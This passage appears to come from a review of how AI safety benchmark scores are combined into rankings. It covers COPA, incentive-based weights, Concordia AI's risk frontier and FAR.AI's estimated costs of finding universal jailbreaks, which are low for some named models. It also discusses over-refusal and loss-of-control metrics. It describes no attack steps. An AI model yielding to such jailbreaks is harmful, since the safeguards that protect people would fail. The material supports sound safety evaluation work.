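Javaloy and colleagues propose COPA ("cumulative-based optimization of the Pareto front"), which produces a ranking but leaves the choice of trade-off to the user.

First, it replaces each score with the share of models that did better on that criterion, which estimates the score's position in the cumulative distribution. The best model gets 0, and a model in the middle gets about 0.5. It then combines these shares u₁, …, uₙ into

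((ω₁u₁)ᵖ + (ω₂u₂)ᵖ + … + (ωₙuₙ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where lower is better. The user sets the weights ω, which sum to 1, and a number p of at least 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 mean that being in the top 25% on the first criterion is worth as much as being in the top 75% on the second. With p = 1, the formula is a weighted average rank. As p rises, the worst weighted result counts for more, and at infinity it is all that counts.

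For example, the method can be applied to XSTest and Skill-Inject, two of the nine benchmarks in the table of 13 models, with p set to infinity. With equal weights, Qwen3.5-397B comes first, because five models beat it on XSTest and two on Skill-Inject. GLM-5 comes first if XSTest has three quarters of the weight, and MiniMax-M2.5 comes first if Skill-Inject has nine tenths. A user can see which model each choice of weights puts first and what that choice gives up.

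With positive weights and a finite p, COPA preserves dominance, because a dominating model has a smaller share on at least one criterion and a larger share on none. When p is infinite, COPA preserves dominance only weakly. However, it can then rank any non-dominated model first, like the weighted minimum described earlier.

COPA has the usual weaknesses of a rank-based method, and Javaloy and colleagues warn users to check the original scores before deciding. They add that COPA may be unsuitable without human judgement when two criteria are perfectly correlated, which is a form of the double counting described earlier.

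### Weighting items by the incentives they create

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, keep the single number but choose its weights to give developers an incentive. A developer decides how to spend its training budget in response to the published weights, so the benchmark's designer tries to choose weights that make this spending do as much good as possible.

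For a score with one item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs),

where w is the social value of improving the item, x is how much improvement a given effort buys, s is the variance of the results and r is the developer's aversion to risk. If w, x and r are all 1, an item with a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a variance of 4 gets 0.2. Noisy items get less weight because a cautious developer demands a higher reward for working on something whose results are unpredictable.

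For several items the formula becomes

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw,

where v and w are now lists of weights and values, M records how effort spent on one item affects the others, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the noise.

The formula can give a negative weight to a behaviour that society values. Suppose society values refusing harmful requests at 0.8 and answering harmless ones at 0.2. Training that improves one makes the other worse, so M has 1s on its diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, and rΣ is the identity matrix. The best weights are then 0.28 for refusing harmful requests and −0.11 for answering harmless ones, so a model that got better at answering harmless requests would lose points. This may be the best incentive under the model's assumptions, but it makes the score useless for ranking models by safety. With no noise, the weights would equal the social values.

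Even when every weight is positive, the formula gives less weight to tests that are noisy or hard to improve on, and tests of rare but catastrophic failures may be both. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release has no reason to discount those tests in this way.

Haupt and colleagues have not yet calculated a full set of weights, but they have estimated the three ingredients separately for general-knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. They based social value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with, so their measure leaves out safety risks to other people. Fine-tuning on example answers was the most efficient way to improve performance on half the questions, while further pretraining was the most efficient for only 14%. An equal-weight average would therefore encourage developers to concentrate on what fine-tuning can fix.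 But the estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and may not apply to the much larger models that safety indices rank.

### Capability against safety

Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, publishes a chart showing each model's capability and safety scores instead of combining them. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In it, Concordia AI defined the *Risk Pareto Frontier* as the set of models for which no other model has both higher capability and lower safety.

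This frontier runs in the opposite direction from a set of non-dominated models because it is meant to pick out the most worrying models. The rationale is that a dangerous skill matters more when safeguards are weak. Most models on it were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Concordia AI found that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

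The chart doesn't require deciding how much extra safety would make up for extra capability. But a model on the frontier isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose three models have capability and safety scores of (90, 95), (70, 60) and (60, 80). The first is the safest, yet it is on the frontier because no other model is more capable. The third is less safe than the first but is off the frontier, because the second is both more capable and less safe than the third. Each axis is also itself an index, so it has the usual problems with weights and missing scores.

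Risk areas can also move in different directions. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An average over all four areas could have hidden this difference.

### The price of an attack

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports safety in dollars. For each model, it estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. The July 2026 results cover four models:

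| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

A price has a natural zero and a familiar unit, so ratios between models are meaningful. It also doesn't saturate as a percentage does, although it can't distinguish the first two models until someone finds a way to break them. The gap of more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models would be hard to see in a table of refusal rates.

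The price measures how hard an attack is to find, not how much harm it would do. It also depends on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figures are based on little effort, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Like a refusal rate, the price should be reported with a measure of over-refusal. It is best used as one of several components, and FAR.AI presents it as a measure of security rather than of safety as a whole.

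### A specification for a headline score

An evaluator who still wants a headline number can make it much easier to check by following six rules:

1. Give every component a positive weight, and publish the weights and the formula. Fix the limits of any normalisation in advance, so that new models don't change the exchange rates.
2. Run the same version of the same tests on every model in the ranking.
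3. Show a missing score as missing, and give a range instead of an average. On the Risk Index, Qwen3.6-max has no result for Agent Red Teaming. Its average would be 46.9 if that result were 0 and 63.6 if it were 100, so the index should print that range instead of 56.3.
4. Publish unrounded component scores, since rounding can create or hide dominance.
5. Give the uncertainty of each component and of the total. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals. If the components' errors are independent, the standard error of a weighted sum is √(w₁²e₁² + … + wₙ²eₙ²), where eᵢ is the standard error of component i.
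6. List the orderings that follow from dominance, and state that the rest depend on the weights. For the seven models with complete results on the Risk Index, the list would have only three entries.
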